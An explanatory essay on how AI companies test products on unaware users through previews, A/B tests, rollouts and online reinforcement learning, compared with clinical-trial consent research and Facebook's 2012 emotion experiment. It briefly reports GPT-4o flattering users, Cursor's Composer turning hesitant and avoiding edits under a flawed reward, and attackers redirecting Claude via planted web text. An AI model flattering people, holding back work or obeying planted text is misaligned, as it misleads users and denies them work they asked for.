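# Do People Know When AI Companies Are Experimenting on Them?

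## How AI companies test on the people who use their products

AI companies learn how their models behave partly by releasing them and watching how people use them. They do this mainly through three practices. A research preview is a public release that the company labels unfinished and uses to gather feedback. An A/B test is an experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares what they do. A staged rollout releases a change to a growing share of users, so that the company can stop it if something goes wrong. Medical ethicists have long worried that patients in clinical trials mistake the study for treatment chosen for their own good, which they call the therapeutic misconception. Users of AI products may make a similar mistake.

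Suppose an office worker named Maria pays for an AI assistant. In January, her app offers her a new tool labeled "research preview." She can see from the label that the tool is unfinished, and she can learn from the launch page that the company wants her feedback. In March, the company writes two sets of hidden instructions for the assistant and randomly assigns her to the set that produces shorter answers. She sees only the shorter answers. Nothing on her screen marks the change, and she has no other version to compare them with. In May, the company releases a new model to a few accounts at a time, and a colleague gets it a week before she does. Maria might see the words "rolling out" in the release notes, or she might only notice that the assistant sounds different.

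### Research previews

In a research preview, the company decides which customers may use a product, and those customers mostly choose for themselves whether to switch it on. Anthropic first released Cowork, a tool that lets its Claude model read, edit and create files on a user's computer, as a research preview for Mac users who subscribed to one of its plans. In the launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), Anthropic explained that it was releasing the tool early because "we want to learn what people use it for". It also warned that Claude could delete local files if instructed to, that it might misread an instruction, and that attackers could try to redirect it through text planted on web pages.

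Anthropic then widened access one subscription plan at a time. According to its *Release notes*, the first subscribers got access on 12 January 2026 and a second plan followed on 16 January. General release came on 9 April, when Anthropic dropped the "preview" label. Everyone in a preview may get the same version, so the company learns more from complaints, requests and patterns of use than from comparing versions. A preview can also be large. Anthropic says Claude Code, its programming tool, went from research preview to billion-dollar product in six months.

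### A/B tests

Web companies ran large numbers of A/B tests well before chatbots. In *A Peek at A/B Testing in the Wild*, Reisman used data from a Princeton project whose software visited the 100,000 most popular websites in January 2016. He counted about 51,000 experiments on the 3,306 sites that used one particular testing service. Some of the experiments varied the wording of news headlines. He could count them only because the service exposed its customers' experiments in code that any browser downloads. Ordinary readers had hardly any way to tell what a site had changed for them.

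*Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) describes the procedure, which is fairly standard, in detail. The company first chooses a measure of success, which should be measurable within a couple of weeks and predict something the company wants in the long run. For a search engine, Kohavi and Longbotham recommend repeat visits. Software then randomly assigns each user to the existing version or the changed one, and keeps them there on later visits. (On sites without a login it assigns the browser, so one person with a phone and a laptop may land in both groups.) The company starts by showing the changed version to a small percentage of users to catch gross errors, then moves towards an even split, which gives the comparison the most statistical power. It logs what people do for at least a week and compares the two groups' averages.

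In a test of an AI product, the two versions can differ in the model, the system prompt (hidden instructions that the company places before the user's text), or a default setting. According to a summary of the complaint *Anthropic, do not A/B test my workflow* (2026), one test of Claude Code varied the system prompt for thousands of users, and its most aggressive version capped the tool's written plans at 40 lines. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, roughly how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium. The company described this as a product change, not an experiment, but a test could vary the same setting, and users would have the same trouble noticing it.

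Users knowingly give some of the data that the company records. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and choices between two side-by-side answers among the measures in its A/B tests of ChatGPT. Users can tell that a test is happening only when they are shown the side-by-side choice. A user who wanted to opt out quoted the notice in a forum thread, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*: "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT." Google's *Feedback policies* describe a similar occasional vote in AI Studio, its workbench for developers.

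The rest is data on users' behaviour, which they supply just by using the product. OpenAI's list includes "usage patterns". In explaining a new default permission setting, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action.

The company alone decides how to act on the test results. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that a proposed update to its GPT-4o model was slightly off, but users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reaction, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

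### Staged rollouts

A staged rollout looks less like research, since its main purpose is to limit the damage if a change goes wrong. Companies announce many of them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 began rolling out in ChatGPT on 7 October 2026 to four of the paid plans. Free users and subscribers to Go, another paid plan, had to wait until at least the next day. Two weeks later a feature for hiding selected chats was "rolling out gradually", and in a September entry on credit scores, OpenAI warned that some eligible users might not see the feature right away.

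There is little difference between a gradual rollout and an A/B test. While only some people have the change, the company has two groups to compare, and if chance decided who went first, the comparison is an experiment even if the company calls it a rollout. Kohavi and Longbotham treat the gradual increase in exposure as the first phase of an experiment. An entry in OpenAI's notes for 26 October 2026 shows how little a customer could infer. OpenAI warned that some subscribers might find one model at a medium setting among their default options, while others would find a different model at a light setting. It gave no reason for the difference and no way to tell who would get which.

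To users, these tests can look like faults. In the forum thread *Why did ChatGPT make editing worse?*, a customer asked whether OpenAI had removed a feature for revising earlier messages or whether a setting would bring it back. Another member replied that OpenAI was testing several versions of message editing on subgroups of users.

### Code names and continuous retraining

Two further arrangements don't fit neatly into any of these forms. In one, a company lets the public try an unreleased model without revealing its name. Arena is a website where visitors send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer may enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label, collect at least 1,000 votes, receive the results privately and have the model taken down. It may enter several variants.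 Arena also shares conversations with the developer after removing personal details. Arena's *FAQ* describes this testing to visitors as early access and a chance to influence which models go forward.

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, does something similar for professional work. Under its *Stealth Program End User License Agreement*, users get free access in return for what they type, and the provider may stay anonymous. On 20 August 2026, a model named Ox Alpha appeared there on these terms. The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* reported that developers were impressed but disagreed about whether it came from the Chinese company Z.ai or from Microsoft. These users knew they were trying out a preview, but not who was keeping their prompts. OpenRouter's listing, *Ox Alpha* (2026), now identifies the model as Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash.

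In the other arrangement, the company keeps retraining the product on live use, so the test never ends. Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it for the programmer to accept or ignore. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how those reactions become training data (RL is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it scores higher). In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing no suggestion scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

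This method requires fresh data from the model being trained, because users' reactions to the previous version don't show how they respond to the current one. Cursor therefore has to put each new version in front of users before it can take the next training step, and each round takes one and a half to two hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

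Cursor does the same with Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor can ship a new version as often as every five hours, after automated checks. In an A/B test, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The scoring also had flaws that affected users. At one stage the reward penalised bad edits but not missing ones, and training pushed Composer to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky work. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward. A programmer using that version would have found the assistant oddly hesitant and had no way of knowing that a scoring rule was the cause.

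### What a test can detect

An invented example shows both the power of an A/B test and its blind spot. A company gives version A to 100,000 users and version B to another 100,000, and counts how many come back the next day. With A, 40.0% return. With B, 40.6% do, which is 600 more people. Two identical versions would also show some gap, by luck, and the standard error measures how large such gaps typically are:

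√(0.400 × 0.600 / 100,000 + 0.406 × 0.594 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0022

The standard error is about 0.22 percentage points. The observed gap of 0.6 points is about 2.7 times as large (z ≈ 2.7), and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in fewer than one test in a hundred, so the gain is statistically clear. With only 1,000 users per version, the standard error would be about 2.2 points and the same gain would be indistinguishable from chance, which is why companies want so many people in their tests.

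If version B also seriously harmed 1 user in 10,000, say by encouraging a delusion, that would be about ten people in the test. If all ten quit the product at once, the return rate would drop by 0.01 percentage points, less than a twentieth of the standard error. If their distress kept them coming back, they would count in B's favour. Counting the harm directly would help if it were otherwise very rare, because ten cases against none is a strong signal. But if each group already had 100 cases from other causes, the difference between 110 and 100 could easily be chance. If the company then released version B to 100 million people, the same rate of harm would mean 10,000 cases.

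Kohavi and Longbotham advise computing hundreds of other measures alongside the main one, and report that doing this reveals surprises in many experiments. This is good advice, but the measures can only cover the kinds of events that someone thought to log.

### Why companies do not stop at the laboratory

AI companies also test their models before release. OpenAI, for example, runs its models through fixed sets of questions, has experts talk to them and checks them for dangerous uses before it begins an A/B test. As with the logged measures, staff can test only for problems they have thought of. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery when it launched the GPT-4o update, and most of its other tests looked good.

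People are also hard to imitate. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor found it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer, and models that play users introduce their own errors. Customers find uses that nobody planned for, too. Anthropic built Claude Code for programming, then created Cowork because people were using Claude Code for almost everything else.

Watching real use without experimenting would not be enough either. Kohavi and Longbotham give the example of Microsoft's Office 365, where customers who see more error messages are less likely to cancel. This is because heavy users meet more errors and also have more reason to stay. Only random assignment can distinguish this kind of correlation from cause and effect. Designers also can't rely on their own judgement, since only about a third of the ideas tested on Microsoft's experimentation platform improved the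 measure they were meant to improve.

The case for gathering evidence from real use is therefore strong, but it is weaker when people have not been told, because companies can find testers in other ways. Arena's visitors come to compare models, and after the GPT-4o episode OpenAI said that it would in some cases add an opt-in "alpha" phase before launch. However, enthusiasts who volunteer may react differently from everyone else, so a company that relied on volunteers alone would learn less about its ordinary customers.

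### Three separate questions

How much the silence matters depends partly on what goes on in users' heads, and there it helps to keep three questions apart.

A user can be in a test without knowing it. Maria was in one in March, when her answers got shorter, and did not know it existed. This is unawareness, which is different from having a mistaken idea of the test.

Users may know that a test is under way and still misunderstand what it is for. In May, Maria may know that some people have the new model and others don't, but suppose that the company picked her because the model suits the way she works. If the company assigned it partly so that it could learn, she has the parallel misconception that her version was chosen to serve her. A notice that a test is under way would not correct this belief unless it also explained how and why the company assigns versions.

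Users who know about a test may still misjudge its risks. Someone who switches on a research preview may know that it is a test, understand that the company wants to learn from her, and still give the tool a folder she can't risk losing. Another user may be alarmed to hear of an experiment that only changes the colour of a button.

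## The misconception found in clinical trials

Medical researchers have spent more than forty years studying how people misunderstand the trials they join. The patients in these studies had agreed to take part in research, which many users of AI products never knowingly do. A large share of the patients still believed that trial staff would treat them as their own doctor would.

### How it was found

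In the early 1980s, the psychiatrists Paul Appelbaum and Loren Roth and their colleague Charles Lidz began to study informed consent in psychiatric research. Informed consent means that a person voluntarily agrees to take part in a study after being told about and understanding its purpose, its risks and the right to leave. Some of the patients they interviewed were in drug trials that assigned treatments at random and gave some people a placebo, which has no active ingredient. The trials were also double-blind, meaning neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what.

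These methods help the research but put the patient at some disadvantage. In ordinary practice, a doctor chooses a drug for the individual patient, sees how he does, and adjusts the dose. If doctors in a trial did the same, the sickest patients might all end up on one of the drugs, and nobody could tell whether a difference in results came from the drugs or from the patients.

One interview from this work became well known, and Appelbaum retold it in a 2021 lecture covered in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception*. The patient, a college-educated 25-year-old woman, was in a trial comparing two medications and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. She knew the trial was meant to find out which treatment worked best, and without prompting she described the three groups and said assignment would be random. When the interviewer asked how her own medication would be selected, she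 said she had no idea and added, "I hope it isn't by chance". She thought each person would probably get the medication they needed. When asked what "random" meant, she defined it well, comparing it to a lottery. She then wondered aloud whether this study worked that way and decided that it did not.

Appelbaum, Roth and Lidz named this mistake the therapeutic misconception in 1982. *False hopes and best data* (Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues, 1987) described it as common even among people who understood randomization, placebos and double-blinding. According to Psychiatric News, the researchers surveyed 88 participants in psychiatric research. Of these, 60% did not know that assignment was random, and 40% expected it to be based on their clinical needs. Half believed their dose would be adjusted to suit them, and 44% did not realize they might get a placebo.

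Some researchers replied that one should expect this of psychiatric patients. Studies of people with other illnesses soon made that hard to maintain.

### What counts as the misconception

The term came into wide use before researchers agreed on its meaning, so studies measured different things under one name and could not be compared. In 2005 a group of scholars met at the University of North Carolina to settle on a definition. *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, 2007) presents the one they reached. People have the therapeutic misconception if they don't understand that the "defining purpose" of clinical research is to produce generalizable knowledge, which means findings intended to hold beyond the patients in the study. The definition applies whether or not those patients might also benefit.

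The group listed five things that participants should understand:

- The trial is designed to answer a scientific question that may help future patients.
- Some procedures, such as an extra test, may serve only the research.
- Doctors usually know less about the risks and benefits of the treatment than they would about a standard one.
- A fixed plan, the protocol, governs the dose and the use of other medicines.
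- The doctor is also acting as an investigator.

These experts considered testing participants by asking whether a study's purpose was to help only the patients in it, only future patients, or both, but even they could not agree on the right answer. Everyone rejected the first option. Some accepted only the second, arguing that a trial exists to advance science and any benefit to participants is a side effect. Others accepted "both", because a doctor can give a patient an experimental drug to learn about it and also because it is a reasonable treatment for that patient. The word "defining" in the final version avoids this dispute without resolving it.

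The definition also does not cover overestimating the chance that a trial will help. Horng and Grady (2003), in *Misunderstanding in Clinical Research*, had already argued for treating this mistake separately, using the example of three imaginary patients with advanced colon cancer. All three want to join the same phase I trial, an early test in humans meant to find the highest safe dose of a drug. The investigator puts the chance of benefit at 5%.

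Mark, a retired engineer, has the therapeutic misconception because he thinks the trial is designed to help people who have run out of options. He also puts his chance of benefit at 30% or more. Susan, a journalist, correctly explains that the trial is meant to find a safe dose, and she knows that hers may be too low to affect her cancer. But she also puts her chance of benefit at around 30%, a mistake Horng and Grady call therapeutic misestimation. Thomas, a painter, accepts that his chance of benefit is 5% and hopes to be among the lucky few. Horng and Grady call this therapeutic optimism and see nothing wrong with it.

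### Optimism in people who understand the trial

Thomas only hopes that he will do well. A patient who believes her chances are better than those of others in her trial is making a different mistake, which psychologists call unrealistic optimism.

*Unrealistic Optimism in Early-Phase Oncology Trials* (Jansen, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2011) studied cancer patients in New York. According to The Hastings Center's *Unrealistic Optimism Appears Common in Early Cancer Trials* (2011), 72% of the 72 patients understood that their trial was meant to advance knowledge and not necessarily to help them. A questionnaire asked them to compare their own chances of five outcomes with those of the other participants. They tended to rate their own chances as better on three: that the trial drug would control their cancer, that they would get some health benefit, and that the drug would not harm them. Any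 one patient might have good reason to think so, but the group as a whole can't have better chances than its own average.

Jansen and colleagues found no significant relationship between this bias and patients' understanding of the trial's purpose, which suggests that explaining the purpose better might not reduce the bias. But a study of only 72 people could easily have missed a modest relationship. A later study by Jansen, Mahadevan and colleagues, *Dispositional optimism and therapeutic expectations in early-phase oncology trials*, did find that unrealistically optimistic patients were more likely to have the therapeutic misconception. So the two mistakes, though different, are probably related.

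Jimmie Holland, a psychiatrist at a New York cancer hospital, objected to treating the bias as a problem. In The ASCO Post's *'Unrealistic Optimism' Poses Ethical Challenges, May Affect Informed Consent Process*, Holland argued that people facing terrible odds often reshape what they hear in order to keep hoping, and that it is unhealthy to call this an aberration. Jansen agreed that a generally hopeful outlook is harmless, but worried about patients who distort the risks and benefits when they apply them to themselves, because they may be basing their consent on that distortion.

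### How common it is

*Therapeutic misconception in clinical research* (Appelbaum, Lidz and Grisso, 2004) was the first large study of the misconception across many illnesses. It drew on interviews with 225 people in 44 trials, most of them not psychiatric. *Assessment of Therapeutic Misconception in Older Schizophrenia Patients With a Brief Instrument* (Dunn, Palmer and colleagues, 2006) summarises the results. It reports that 31% had mistaken beliefs about how far the trial would tailor treatment to them, and 51% had unreasonable beliefs about the benefits, given the trial's methods. Altogether, 62% made at least one of these mistakes, and 46 people made both. People who were older, had less education or described their health as worse were more likely to be mistaken.

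The often-remembered figure of 62% combines two mistakes, expecting individual treatment and overestimating the benefit. Henderson and colleagues would not count the second as part of the misconception. The 31% who expected individual treatment are closer to what Appelbaum, Roth and Lidz first described.

Rebecca Pentz, a research ethicist at Emory University, and her colleagues reported higher rates of the misconception in phase I cancer research in 2012. Fox News' *Cancer trial participants may have misconceptions* reports that they asked 95 patients whether the trial was meant to help research or to help them personally, and whether the study or their own doctor decided on the treatment. Only 31 answered both correctly, so about two-thirds got at least one wrong. Fifty-nine patients put their chance of some personal benefit at 70% or higher. Duke Health reported in 2003 that fewer than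 5% of phase I patients had historically responded to the experimental treatment. "Some personal benefit" is a looser standard than a response to the drug, since a patient might value the close monitoring, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap that wide. All the patients came from one centre, and most were white and well off.

Appelbaum, Lidz and their collaborators published a standard questionnaire in the same year. Its ten items give a total score from 10 to 50, with higher scores indicating a stronger misconception. One item states that the study aims to give each person the best available treatment. They tested the questionnaire on trial participants at four medical centres, and Psychiatric News reports that 50.5% showed the misconception in at least one respect. Of the participants, 24.5% expected individual treatment, 35% misjudged the place of personal benefit, and only 15% misunderstood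 the study's purpose.

The wording of the question greatly affects these rates. Thong, Foo and colleagues (2016), in *Therapeutic Misconception in Psychiatry Research*, reviewed 31 studies and found rates from 12.5% to 86%. The lowest rate came from questions about the purpose of the research, and the highest from a study in which participants had to name a risk or disadvantage arising from the trial's design, which is much harder than agreeing or disagreeing with a statement.

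Follow-up questions can show that participants understand more, or less, than their first answers suggested. In one study of Parkinson's disease, half the participants misstated the trial's purpose at first, but further questions showed that they knew it was broadly meant to help future patients. The woman in the 1982 interviews would have passed a test on randomization, and the interviewers found her mistake only by asking about her own case. A short questionnaire can therefore lead researchers to count people as confused when they 've only answered loosely, and to miss people who can describe the design but don't believe it applies to them.

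People can understand how a clinical trial works, and some groups understand it well. In a trial for children with autism, 72% of parents knew that treatment would not be assigned according to their child's needs, and over 90% knew that their child might get a placebo.

### Why good consent forms do not prevent it

Lidz and colleagues (2015), in *Why Is Therapeutic Misconception So Prevalent?*, argue that the misconception arises mainly because researchers and patients bring different frames, or ways of making sense of things, to the same conversation. They consider this more important than researchers explaining trials badly or sick people being unable to follow the explanation. The researcher sees a scientific design for finding out whether a treatment works, while the patient sees an illness and wants to know what can be done about it. More facts won't change the patient's frame, because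 the patient fits each new fact into it.

*Therapeutic misconception and the appreciation of risks in clinical trials* (Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2004) reports interviews with 155 people in 40 trials about the risks and disadvantages of taking part. Nearly half (45.8%) mentioned problems with the experimental treatment, usually side effects, but only 13.5% mentioned anything that came from the research design, such as random assignment, placebos or restrictions on other treatment. Almost a quarter could name no disadvantage. Any patient knows to ask about side effects, but they have to see the trial as a researcher does to recognize that being assigned a drug at random might also be a disadvantage.

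The setting of a trial encourages the misconception. Thong and colleagues point out that researchers wear white coats, use the same equipment and take blood the same way as in ordinary care. Patients may take the trial's safety checks for side effects as proof of personal attention. Language contributes too. Mary Faith Marshall, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, told Reuters Health that consent forms sometimes use the word "patient" where "research participant" would be more accurate. Appelbaum has pointed to trials with acronyms like BEST, MAGIC and MIRACL, though he thinks researchers rarely or never set out to deceive.

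Some doctors share a version of this belief. Henderson and colleagues cite a survey in which 20% of oncologists thought the main purpose of research was to ensure that participants get state-of-the-art therapy. If a patient's doctor thinks this, the patient is unlikely to learn otherwise from a consent form.

One popular part of this explanation, that people are misled when a doctor they already know recruits them, has weaker support. If it were true, people who already know the doctor should be more confused. But in the autism trial, parents who already had a relationship with the clinician were less likely to mistake the assignment for individual care (14%, compared with 27% of parents overall). This is a single study, and parents deciding for a child may be unusually careful.

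### A twelve-minute explanation

If the patient's frame is the problem, researchers should try to change it before describing any particular trial. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea in a randomized trial. It recruited people under treatment for heart disease, cancer, diabetes, high blood pressure or depression, and 154 completed the study. Everyone watched a narrated consent presentation for an imaginary trial about their own illness. About half first watched a 12-minute slideshow on how research differs from care.

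The slideshow began by explaining that researchers run a trial because they do not know which treatment is better. It then explained why treatments are assigned by chance and the researchers can't influence the assignment, why the protocol limits doses and other medicines, and why neither patient nor doctor knows who is taking what. It ended by explaining that these procedures are meant to make the results valid, not to improve the participants' care.

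People who saw only the ordinary consent presentation averaged 30.9 on the ten-item questionnaire, while those who also saw the slideshow averaged 24.9. (The abstract gives 26.4, but the full results report 24.9 and a six-point difference.) The 95% confidence interval for the difference was about 2 to 10 points, so the slideshow very probably reduced the misconception, but its effect could have been small or large. Christopher and colleagues equate six points with moving from wrong to right on two or three of the ten items. Plenty of confusion remained. People with more education scored better in both groups.

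Researchers had worried that patients who understood trials would refuse to join them. When asked to decide on the spot, 56% of the ordinary group and 52% of the slideshow group said they would take part, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is encouraging, but Christopher and colleagues had not recruited enough people to settle the question. A rough calculation from their figures puts the slideshow's effect anywhere from a drop of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 12, and a 20-point drop would hurt any trial that already struggles to find volunteers. The participants also weren't deciding about a real trial, and it is easier to agree to a hypothetical one.

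In this study, even specialists in the therapeutic misconception were content to leave participants unaware of a random assignment when they thought it mattered little. Participants learned from a fact sheet that they would see one of two consent presentations, but the researchers did not tell them that the choice would be random. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on people before it starts, had waived written consent because the study carried minimal risk.

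### Whether the mistake invalidates consent

Horng and Grady argue that mistaking a trial for personal care undermines consent, because the person has agreed to something other than the actual study. They consider a mistaken estimate of the odds less serious, since people can choose freely without knowing exact probabilities. But it becomes serious when the error is large or concerns something that matters a great deal to the person. Their example is a cellist who joins a chemotherapy trial believing the chance of hearing loss is 10% when it is 90%.

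Critics question both how the misconception is identified and how researchers try to correct it. Thong and colleagues report an argument by Swekoski and Barnbaum that the woman in the 1982 interviews understood research perfectly well but was unrealistically optimistic about her own case. If so, her consent was informed in at least one important sense. Thong and colleagues add that researchers who insist on correcting people's beliefs risk being paternalistic, and that turning away those who fail a test of understanding gives researchers less reason to explain themselves better.

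Much of the disagreement is about whether a mistake matters only if it affects the decision. If a patient would have joined anyway, perhaps out of altruism or for the close monitoring, her misconception may seem harmless. The 2017 trial offers some support for this view. People willing to join the imaginary trial had an average misconception score of 27.9, and those who were unwilling averaged 27.8, so the misconception does not appear to have drawn people in. But the comparison can't show what any individual would have done with a better understanding, and real patients with few options may reason differently.

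Henderson and colleagues reject the premise, arguing that researchers can wrong people who lack information essential to their decision even if those people benefit and suffer no physical harm. They call this a dignitary injury, and in their view it does not matter whether the patient would have said yes. Appelbaum adds a practical reason for researchers to care. Some participants get angry when they eventually discover that they had a placebo or that their treatment was chosen at random, and some have sued. He warns that such people never join another trial and that their families and friends become suspicious too.

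Horng and Grady would sometimes tolerate the misconception, after a genuine attempt to correct it, where the trial closely resembles ordinary care. For example, a late-stage comparison of a new drug with the standard one may give a patient almost the same treatment she would have had anyway. A high prospect of personal benefit can also be a reason to tolerate the misconception, since the trial is then likely to serve the patient's own goals.

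This last point matters more as early trials change. The old figure of under 5% came from trials whose participants mostly had little to gain. A trial of a drug that targets a particular mutation, open only to patients whose tumours carry it, may offer much better odds. A patient's alternatives matter as much as the odds. Thong and colleagues mention people with HIV in the 1980s, for whom a trial was one of the only ways to get any treatment. It would be strange to call them confused for joining in the hope of being treated.

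If the drug really did help 30% of patients, Susan would no longer be mistaken. Mark's estimate would also be accurate, but he would still be wrong to think that the doctors could choose his dose for his sake. If he did badly on the protocol's dose, he might wait for an adjustment that the doctors were not free to make.

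## The Facebook emotional contagion study

In January 2012, Facebook experimented on 689,003 of its users without telling them, whereas the patients who misunderstood their clinical trials knew they had joined one. The public found out in June 2014, when a scientific journal published the results. The argument that followed left an unusually full record of how people react to such news.

In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) asked whether people catch emotions from each other through text alone. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was Hancock's graduate student when the experiment ran. Earlier research had found that friends' moods tend to match, but friends also share experiences, so a match does not prove that one person's mood affected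 another's. According to a rival theory, reading about other people's happiness makes us feel worse by comparison.

### How Facebook withheld posts

The News Feed is the main list of friends' posts that people see when they open Facebook. Friends usually write more than anyone can read, so a ranking algorithm always leaves some posts out. From 11 to 18 January, Facebook added another filter for some people who used the site in English.

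Software classified a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive words, and negative if it contained one from a negative list. Facebook ran two parallel experiments, one withholding positive posts and the other withholding negative ones. Each time a person loaded the feed, each post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being withheld, depending on the person's user ID. A withheld post stayed on the page of the friend who posted it and could still appear in the feed at another time. The experiments did not affect private messages.

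Each experiment needed its own control group, because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and 22.4% contained negative ones. Someone who lost 10% of positive posts lost 4.68% of the whole feed, so Kramer and colleagues compared that person with someone who lost 4.68% of posts at random. For negative posts, the figure was 2.24%. Without these control groups, a difference in results might have come from losing more posts, whatever their tone.

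The researchers then measured the percentage of positive and negative words in each person's own posts. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once during the week. Two of the groups, roughly 310,000 of these people, had emotional posts withheld from their feeds, and the other two were controls. The four groups wrote more than 122 million words in total.

### What changed

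The table shows differences from the control group in percentage points. The figures in brackets are standardized effect sizes (Cohen's d), meaning the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals typically vary.

| Posts withheld | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 (0.02) | +0.04 (0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 (0.008) | −0.07 (0.02) |

People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote. This is an effect size of 0.02, which only a very large experiment could detect. If word use followed a bell curve, a random person from the control group would have a larger share of positive words than a random person from the group that saw fewer positive posts about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

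The published effect size of d = 0.001 looks like a mistake. With two equal groups, d is roughly 2t/√N, where t is the test statistic and N is the total number of people. The paper gives t = 2.71 for that result, and 2 × 2.71/√310,000 is about 0.01, which is still a tiny effect. The same formula reproduces the other three values.

People shown fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words than their controls, and those shown fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. This may have interested Facebook more than the emotional result, since Kramer and colleagues described the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging. Robinson Meyer (2014) pointed out in *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment* that the company now knew at least one way to get its users to write more.

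### Whether anyone felt different

Kramer and colleagues inferred users' moods from their words rather than asking how they felt, relying on earlier evidence that the word lists track people's reported mood. John Grohol, who founded a psychology website, objected that the software suits essays better than short posts. It would count "happy" as a positive word in "I am not happy." This kind of error should affect the experimental and control groups alike, so it probably didn't create the difference between them, but it does make the difference harder to interpret.

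The psychologist Tal Yarkoni defended the study in *In defense of Facebook* (2014) but doubted that it had shown contagion. He argued that people can adjust their behaviour to others' emotions without catching them, and that a few such adjustments could account for effects this small. Suppose a man is about to post a joke, sees that a friend is grieving, and decides not to. If Facebook hides the friend's post, he posts the joke, and the software records more positive words although he feels no happier. Tact of this kind could explain why hiding negative posts increased positive words, which Kramer and colleagues argued mimicry alone could not explain.

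The averages also can't show how the effect was distributed. An average change of one word in a thousand could mean that everyone shifted slightly, or that a few people shifted a lot and most didn't shift at all. The experiment produced no evidence of serious harm, but the researchers had no measure that would have identified a user who was already depressed and got worse.

How much the effect's small size matters depends on whether one considers a single user or all of them. In the paper, Kramer and colleagues argued that even an effect of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. After the outcry, Kramer stressed how little the experiment had affected the people in it. Both statements can be true, but a company can't expect much sympathy when it publishes an effect as important and later calls it negligible.

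### Whether users had agreed

The paper deals with consent in a single sentence. Kramer and colleagues considered the work consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy because software counted the words and no researcher saw any text. Every user accepts that policy when opening an account, which they regarded as "informed consent for this research". Whether researchers read the posts matters for privacy, but not for whether users had agreed to let Facebook hide posts from them.

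The policy in force that January dated from September 2011. *In re*, a case page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, says the policy listed uses such as measuring advertisements and suggesting friends, and did not mention research, testing or analysis. Facebook added "research" to the list in May 2012, four months after the experiment. According to the Benton Institute's *Facebook Added 'Research' To User Agreement 4 Months After Emotion Manipulation Study*, Kashmir Hill of Forbes reported the change, which was visible in a marked-up comparison that Facebook had posted.

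Facebook replied that it had always asked permission to use people's information to improve its services. In a statement quoted in *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began* (Vincent, 2014), it called the idea that it had done research without permission "complete fiction". It argued that companies use customers' information to improve their services whether or not their policies contain the word "research".

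The omission of "research" from Facebook's data use policy was embarrassing, but including the word would not have made anyone's consent informed. Robinson Meyer noted that by 2014 the policy ran to more than 9,000 words and used "research" twice. A user who read all of it would still have learned nothing about this experiment. Psychologists sometimes have to hide a study's purpose while it is running, but their professional code requires them to explain the deception by the time they finish collecting data. The paper does not mention any such explanation.

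### Who reviewed the experiment

For some days nobody outside Cornell and Facebook could tell whether an IRB had approved the study. Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the paper for *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), told reporters that the authors' university board had approved it. She later explained that the authors' letter had referred to Cornell's approval for a "pre-existing dataset". Some of the study's defenders had relied on such reports. Yarkoni wrote in a follow-up post, *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, that he had believed the authors had IRB approval.

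Cornell then issued a statement, which The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) presents alongside the other accounts. The university said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only results, not users' data. Its board had therefore concluded that he was not directly engaged in research on people and that it did not need to review the study.

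This is hard to reconcile with the paper, which credits all three authors with designing the research. Cornell described Hancock and Guillory's early role as "initial discussions". If those discussions shaped the experiment, they became involved before the data existed, even if Facebook had finished collecting it by the time Cornell's board considered the matter.

Specialists disagreed about whether Cornell had made a mistake. VentureBeat reported that Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, agreed that federal policy did not require Cornell's board to review the study. Experts cited in Relias Media's *Special Report* thought the case was unclear, because federal rules covered Cornell but not Facebook. Discover reported the view that a university board would probably have approved the experiment if it had reviewed it. That may be right, but a board could also have asked for changes, such as telling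 users afterwards.

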